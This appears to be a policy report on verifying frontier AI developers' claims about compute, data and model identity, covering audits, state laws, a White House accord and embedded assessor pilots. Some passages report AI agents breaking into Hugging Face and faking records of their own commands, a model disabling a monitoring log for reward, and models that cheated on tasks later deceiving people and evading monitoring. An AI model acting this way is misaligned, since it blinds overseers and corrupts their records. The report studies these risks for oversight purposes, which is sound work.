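Of the three claims in the running example, the identity claim is again the easiest to support. An auditor could compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights on the production servers, check the release records for the whole period, and replay a sample of customers' requests. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to make this comparison at AAL-2. The opinion might read:

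*In our opinion, from 1 March to 31 August the public service ran only weights that the testing team had tested, in the configurations listed below.*

The list should cover the standing instructions, filters and tools, since the weights alone don't determine how the service behaves.

An auditor can check the compute claim by comparing estimates from different sources. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 1 trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. If the job records show 20,000 chips running for 130 days at the speed assumed earlier, that total is also about 9 × 10^25. If the electricity bills are more consistent with 170 days, the total could be nearly 1.2 × 10^26, and the auditor has to find out what the chips were used for in the other 40 days.

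An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 could support an opinion on the runs that the developer declared, but not a statement that there were no others, because it can miss undeclared runs. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at these lower levels will probably have to take claims about the use of computation on trust. A careful auditor would therefore limit the opinion to "declared runs", and a supervisor who overlooked that limit would think the audit had established much more than it had.

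An auditor should refuse to sign a claim that a dataset contains no banned material. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds none that are banned. That gives 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the dataset is banned, but a dataset of a billion documents could still contain nearly a million banned ones. The auditor could instead attest that a particular filtering program ran on every declared file and that the developer removed whatever it flagged. Another option is an "agreed-upon procedures" report, in which the auditor lists the checks and their results and gives no overall opinion.

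### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's law was enacted in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. New York's was enacted in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires an independent audit. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

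Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent third-party audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Much of the published commentary on these laws comes from law firms like this one, which sell compliance advice.

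The Illinois audit measures a developer against its own published framework, so a developer can make its audit easier by promising less. Akerman, another law firm, loosely compares the law to securities regulation because it makes companies disclose their plans without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects that a framework must address, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. Training data and total computation aren't on that list. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model before release, the audit could cover something close to the identity claim, but it probably won't cover the data claim if the developer promises nothing about its data.

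The compute claim also affects whether these laws apply. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and Illinois closely follows California's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that says all its models stayed below the limit is in effect saying that it doesn't need an audit, so the state would need some other way to check the compute claim.

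### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
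- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved and receives their reports.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

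The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the government's AI task force to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reproduces parts of the White House statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

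Stan points out that no date has been set for finishing an audit. The pledges also remain voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check.

The accord also leaves open what kind of audit it means. Its wording could cover an evaluator who spends three weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities or an auditor who spends six months checking whether staff followed the company's procedures. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does omit these points.

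### The audited company pays

The company under audit usually pays the auditor and can hire a different one after a bad report. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the risk of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients, and Brundage and colleagues write that conflicts of interest persisted even after the United States tightened its rules. AI evaluators also need the developer's goodwill to get access, which gives them another reason to be cautious.

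AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires fees that don't depend on the result. Auditors may still worry about losing next year's contract, so Brundage and colleagues also recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that audit firms not sell consulting to the companies they audit.

Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15%. AI auditors would find such a limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. If an audit firm's only clients were the six signatories of the accord and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its revenue. The firm could stay below the limit by taking other work. Regulators could instead set a higher limit for AI, but that would weaken the protection.

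A more thorough remedy would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, and an oversight body could assign auditors and pay them from it. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. Under the accord, the companies will instead hire their own auditors by that date.

They also favour an oversight body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could set standards, re-examine audits and withdraw credentials. Auditors already have reason to fear writing an unwelcome report, and this would give them reason to fear approving a bad one too. The body would probably need legislation to have real power.

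### No agreed criteria

Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier systems. Without a shared standard, two auditors could examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions even if neither made a mistake, and the developer could hire whichever had the easier test.

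The paper suggests that auditors start with laws, international standards and the companies' own commitments, and have experts fill the gaps. Auditors could also publish their questions and measures of success before they see any results. Detailed rules are risky because developers may learn to satisfy them while the danger lies in something the rules don't cover. The paper therefore recommends keeping an audit's goals stable and changing its methods as the technology changes.

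Some commercial standards already exist, including a joint offering that Desai mentions from AICPA, an accountants' body, and AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own certification for AI agents and includes quarterly retesting. Both organisations have an interest in its success. The offering may help businesses choose an agent, but testing a finished agent doesn't establish how much computation or which data went into the model.

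The objection is weaker for claims about what a developer did than for claims that a model is safe. An auditor can check whether two hashes match, and a rule for counting operations is much easier to write than a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Auditors could begin with claims about what a developer did while the criteria for safety are still in dispute.

### Too few auditors

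Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. On this view, an audit can't cover a role that none of the auditors understands. If Chiodo is right, auditing all the leading developers would require many people whom those developers also want to hire.

Many existing experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that these experts could disclose their holdings and answer narrow technical questions as subcontractors. A lead auditor without shares would take responsibility for the whole report. Accounting firms could work with AI evaluators and security testers, and automation could take over routine checks. These measures would stretch the supply of experts, but an annual requirement in Illinois and six new contracts under the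 accord will increase demand.

Chiodo's standard also seems stricter than some audits need. An experienced IT auditor can compare release records with test records, and an accountant can reconcile chip-hours with invoices. Judging whether a developer's tests for biological weapons risks were any good takes a specialist, and there are far fewer such specialists than IT auditors or accountants.

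## Giving auditors secure access inside the developer

Even a well-qualified auditor can judge only what the developer lets them see. Auditors who use the same interface as paying customers can't count the operations used to train the model, but letting them copy anything could expose the company's most valuable secrets. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, on quite different terms.

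### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, so the auditor can examine the model's workings and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training code, data, documents and internal test results. It can also include help from staff.

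The paper's arguments for white-box access mostly concern capability evidence. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave, and can train the model further to bring out knowledge that ordinary questions don't reveal. The weights are less useful as process evidence. Their hash supports the identity claim, but the weights don't show how many operations produced them or which documents the developer used. To check the compute and data claims, the auditor needs job records, the dataset and people who can explain both.

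Queries alone confirm almost nothing about how a model was developed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Documents, by contrast, might describe a model that the company no longer runs. The paper also observes that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which worries developers.

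### Locked rooms and managed laptops

Other industries have dealt with this worry for decades. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the research organisation GovAI, describes several of their methods. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers. They cannot take copies away, and every inspection is logged. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms inside the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. Companies planning a merger put competitively sensitive files in a "clean room", and nobody may remove material from it.

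An AI developer could similarly give auditors company laptops, restrict their accounts to the systems under review, log their queries, and screen whatever they want to take away. Charnock and colleagues think this can be safer than remote access, which exposes login details to the internet. Someone who stole those details might be able to copy the weights or plant a backdoor.

A locked room can't stop auditors from remembering what they read or overhearing conversations unrelated to the audit. Developers can reduce the risk of this information leaking by vetting auditors and barring them from joining a competitor for a time. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an auditor could in some respects pose less risk than an employee who can move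 straight to a rival.

These controls can also weaken an audit. A query log shows the developer what the auditor suspects, and staff may speak less frankly in front of an escort. A third party could hold the log instead and open it only if there were signs of misuse.

### Letting the program visit the data

An auditor can sometimes learn a fact about secret data without reading any of it. Researchers who study confidential health records often work in controlled environments where staff screen the results before release. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many documents in the declared dataset a filter for exploit code would flag. The check could work like this:

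1. The auditor writes a counting program, and the developer inspects its source code.
2. The developer runs the program on a computer that holds the dataset and has no outside connection.
3. The program recomputes the dataset's root hash and compares it with the published commitment, so that the developer can't substitute a cleaner dataset.
4. A reviewer confirms that the output contains only the agreed items, here one count and one hash, and releases it to the auditor.

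Limiting the output protects large secrets well. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, so a malicious program that could release 100 bytes per run would need 10 billion runs to extract it. The limit doesn't protect small secrets such as a learning rate, which fits in a few bytes. Repeated questions can also reveal more than either side intended. If a filter flags 4,012 files in the whole dataset and 4,011 when one particular file is left out, the auditor knows that the filter flagged that file. The two sides therefore need to agree on the questions as well as the format of the answers.

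The auditor has to know that the developer ran the program and didn't make up the result. Someone could watch the run, or the program could run in an enclave that signs the result. For early pilots, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has suggested that developers run the evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints. This is simpler but requires more trust in the developer.

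### From testing models to working inside companies

Embedded assessment is meant for cases where auditors can't prepare a program in advance because they don't yet know what to ask. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's own controls, which outsiders can't examine by questioning a model.

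The first attempt took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The assessor found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, one of which METR considered very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. This is fairly good evidence that access to live systems helps, although one person testing part of the company's monitoring can't establish much about the rest of the company.

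METR and Redwood Research then investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. The visit grew from two planned days to six. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. They delegated much of the work to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

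They also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and that in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands. A developer can therefore hand over its logs honestly and still give the auditor a false account, and signing the logs would not correct it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, including some information about computation and training, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and report their conclusions.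 It also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their tasks are narrower, and each agreement covers different material.

| Developer and assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments by a team of six | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
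| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Testing four claims about subversion, with six people over four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, intervention records, monitoring systems, researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |
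| OpenAI and METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts, monitoring records | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Using models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The two companies differ most in who decides what the assessors may see. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

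Apollo has unusual rules for publishing what it learns in conversations. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo's team that a training task rewarded tampering, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing an offhand mistake as fact, but it gives OpenAI some control over its employees' testimony. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

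OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles include time to fix problems before the findings come out. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about how the company trained a model months ago.

Transluce has the clearest published route for disputes. Disagreements go to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, but a supervisor outside the company would see only the public version, which can't include results from the internal-only models.

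The assessors have kept some right to describe the limits they worked under. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls permission to explain such conditions an essential part of its agreement. METR can disclose whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings. Without these rights, a supervisor couldn't tell whether an assessor had found nothing wrong or had never seen the relevant files.

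### The promise of employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the team at Apollo, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

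Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said the promise was an overstatement that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak had direct knowledge of OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, but the company had recently fired him, so he may also have had a grievance.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

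The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme fulfils OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, as OpenAI claims. He also questions whether Goodfire's role counts as an assessment, since it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

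The critics seem right about the promise. An assessor with a fixed list of files and contacts is much less likely to come across an undeclared training run than an employee-like assessor, who might notice one in a job queue, a budget meeting or a chat channel. A narrow assignment can still produce a good answer to a narrow question, and Apollo's and METR's access to training records goes well beyond ordinary testing before release.

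### What would make an assessment credible

On 18 September, before either company had announced its detailed terms, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, control their own reports, and accept no payment that depends on the result.
- Companies should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose disagreements.
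- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect a short list of critical interests, such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

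OpenAI's choice of four organisations fits the second condition well. The company's terms fall short of the access condition, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the openness condition.

Charnock and colleagues address similar concerns with seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle in advance: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, what terms apply, what to publish, and who hears about serious problems. They recommend that evaluators be present continuously because a company's internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews with extra visits after serious incidents. Developers would find it harder to prepare for unannounced visits, but vetting staff and arranging secure access at short notice could be expensive.

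They recommend giving evaluators direct access to systems, conversations with staff and internal documents, so that evaluators can check each source against the others. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually, if nobody fixed the problem, to a government body. This last step is essential for an outside supervisor, and it would need legal preparation. Developers may worry that a court could order the release of whatever evaluators write down. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

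The paper concentrates on how companies monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally. It treats compliance with agreements to slow development as a later extension. The OpenAI pilots have a similar emphasis, and none of their published tasks is to determine how much computation went into a model or whether customers receive the version that was tested. Embedded assessors would be well placed to check both, but their assignment would have to include these checks.

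### Testing one claim about training

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This resembles the attestation engagement described in the previous section, and makes it harder for a report to become a general endorsement. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion, which means a model trying to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. In Apollo's view, every frontier developer must be able to claim that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that it never happened during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

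Take the claim that training did not reward subversion. In reinforcement learning, a grading program scores the model's attempts at each task, and a badly written task can reward sabotage without the developer intending it. Charnock and colleagues list several of the records an assessor would need, and the evidence might look like this:

| Record | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
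| Tasks and grading programs | Tampering with safeguards never improves the score in a random sample | A model can score well by disabling a safeguard |
| Training transcripts with scores | Attempts at subversion are rare and score badly | They score above average |
| Reward settings | The score ignores the model's private reasoning | The score depends partly on that reasoning |
| Checkpoints from the whole run | Signs of subversion stay rare throughout | They increase, or increase and then suddenly vanish |
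| Warnings and later changes | Staff repaired flagged tasks before using them | Training continued on a task after a warning |

Suppose the model attempted a programming task 1,000 times and switched off a monitoring log in 40 of them. If those 40 attempts scored 0.9 on average and the others 0.5, training made switching off the log more likely, even if doing so didn't cause the higher scores, because this kind of training generally reinforces everything the model did in a successful attempt. One such task would refute the claim.

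Confirming the claim is much harder, because a random sample can easily miss a handful of faulty tasks among thousands, and assessors would still have to recognise the fault in any faulty task the sample included. Assessors also need to choose the sample themselves from a complete list of tasks. A signed log of every task the training platform loaded would help provide that list, if the platform was trustworthy. Similarly, if OpenAI picks the "selected" checkpoints that Apollo receives, their value depends on how OpenAI picks them.

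The reward settings and checkpoints matter because a model can learn to hide the evidence. Charnock and colleagues mention a configuration error at Anthropic that let a model's private reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes. Rewarding reasoning this way can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which would make the transcripts less reliable. They also report that OpenAI's o3 model went from mentioning being tested in 2% of cases to over 20% during a reinforcement learning run. An assessor who saw only the final checkpoint couldn't tell when such a change began or which tasks might have caused it.

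Developers' own checks are incomplete too. Anthropic screens tasks for incentives to seek power, but it hasn't measured how well the screening works and acknowledges that it found some problematic tasks only after using them in training. Honest assessors would therefore probably report that they found no reward for subversion in a stated sample of tasks, and list the records they didn't see.

### Results so far

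METR's pilot in March found that Anthropic's monitoring missed some of what the company's internal agents did, according to Charnock and colleagues. Results from the new pilots at OpenAI will take some time. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot won't end before about mid-March 2027.

The closer arrangement at Anthropic has already led to two publications, both dated 5 November. One examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and the other reviews the corresponding part of its risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers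 move faster.

The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a considerably broader power than the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is an improvement on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with several developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, that report left out some supporting context without specifically noting each omission.

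METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it, so the assessment rests largely on METR's judgement. A supervisor with legal authority could ask for the unredacted version, or send its own specialists to examine the same records.

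## What a verified process shows about a model's capabilities

Like the evidence METR saw at Anthropic, verified facts about a model's development can leave room for several conclusions about what it can do. Suppose the developer in the running example has convinced a verifier that training took 8 × 10^25 operations and that the dataset contained no instructions for exploiting software flaws. The supervisor would like to conclude that the model can't break into well-defended computers. That conclusion depends on four premises:

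1. The record is true and complete.
2. The quantities in it predict what the model can do.
3. Nothing that happens later changes the model's abilities.
4. The supervisor can tell what the record means.

Logs, replay, zero-knowledge proofs, trusted hardware and audits can all give fairly strong support to the first premise for the runs a developer declares, but much weaker support for runs it hides. Even a perfect record would not settle the other premises.

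### How well training compute predicts ability

For several years, training compute was a fairly good guide to what a model could do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because better models needed enormous quantities of chips and energy, which regulators can track, and because "scaling laws" roughly predicted what a given training run would produce.

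A scaling law is a formula fitted to many earlier training runs. In the version that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their Chinchilla model, a model with N weights, trained on D tokens, should reach a loss of

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where a lower loss means better predictions of text. If the developer chooses the best mix of weights and tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.85 for 10^25 operations and 1.80 for 10^26. Nothing in the formula reveals whether the model at 1.80 can find a software flaw that the model at 1.85 would miss. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities.

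The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to help decide which models get closer scrutiny. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can rebut this. Developers of such models have to notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The testing, not the compute figure, is supposed to establish what these models can do.

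A fixed compute threshold becomes less informative as developers learn to get more out of each operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures this improvement by combining models' scores on a common capability scale with data on their training compute, then statistically separating the gains due to extra compute from those due to better software. If a later model matches an earlier one's score with a third of the compute, software efficiency has tripled.

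*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found faster gains, though broadly consistent with earlier work. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 11 in the 28 months between August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, and December 2026. A developer could therefore match a 10^25-operation model from August 2024 with roughly 9 × 10^23 operations. The plausible range gives a factor between 4 and nearly 50. The Commission can adjust the Act's 10^25-operation threshold, but it would have to keep doing so using estimates this uncertain.

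Reinforcement learning complicates the relationship further. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. A supervisor can add the operations used for reinforcement learning to the total, but each may improve a model much more, or much less, than an operation used for pretraining. A single total doesn't show this difference, and there are also disputes over which operations to count.

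A total of training computation doesn't include the computation a model uses to answer questions. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult mathematics exam with one attempt each. With the same weights, taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

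The effect can be large for hacking, because an attacker can easily tell when an exploit works. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A supervisor with a perfect training log would still need to know how many attempts an attacker can afford.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some predict the score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and use that to predict the score. The paper's main forecasts use a method that starts from release date and doesn't use training compute. The paper warns that these forecasts might be too low because the method ignores recent gains from the compute models use while answering.

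High training compute is still a good reason to examine a model closely. Low compute is a much weaker reason to leave one alone.

### What the training data predicts

Evidence about training data can sometimes support a more specific conclusion, that a model lacks particular dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities.

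This is encouraging for the data claim, since it suggests that a model verified to have been trained without certain material may lack the related knowledge. However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it came with the question, as it might from a search tool.

The inference is weaker for software exploits. Facts about a particular pathogen come from a fairly small body of specialised text, but finding a software flaw draws heavily on general programming skill. A developer could remove every document about exploits and still train a model that reads code well enough to find flaws. Reinforcement learning on ordinary debugging tasks could improve that skill without adding any banned documents to the dataset.

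### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring progress by perplexity instead of compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models this way because modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and other training methods mostly harness that intelligence.

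Suppose a model reads three tokens, to which it had given probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as pretraining loss, is

−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

and its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. A better model gives the true tokens higher probabilities and gets a lower score.

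Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it also reflects improvements in training methods. If a developer gets twice as much out of each operation, perplexity falls while total compute stays the same. Perplexity also looks fairly easy to verify, since a verifier can identify the pretrained checkpoint by its hash and run it on new text. An enclave could sign the score, as it can for other benchmarks, and the zero-knowledge system zkLLMPoT was built to prove scores of this kind. Strictly speaking, a perplexity score is evidence of capability, though very general evidence.

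With the proposal, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's codebase that OpenAI had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

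The proposal includes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight days later, OpenAI's leaders similarly asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

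### Objections from Kaplan and others

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

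The figures make this objection hard to dismiss. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, by the Chinese technology blogger 极客慢生活 (2026), gives four OpenAI models' losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Epoch AI's public index has similar scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
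| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

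The gap is even larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 152. A supervisor who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of that improvement.

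Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models with published weights, scores at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If this held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if developers under a limit moved their effort to other kinds of training.

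Kaplan expects that response. A limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in situations they hadn't been trained on. Developers could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods, then progress rapidly once the limit was lifted.

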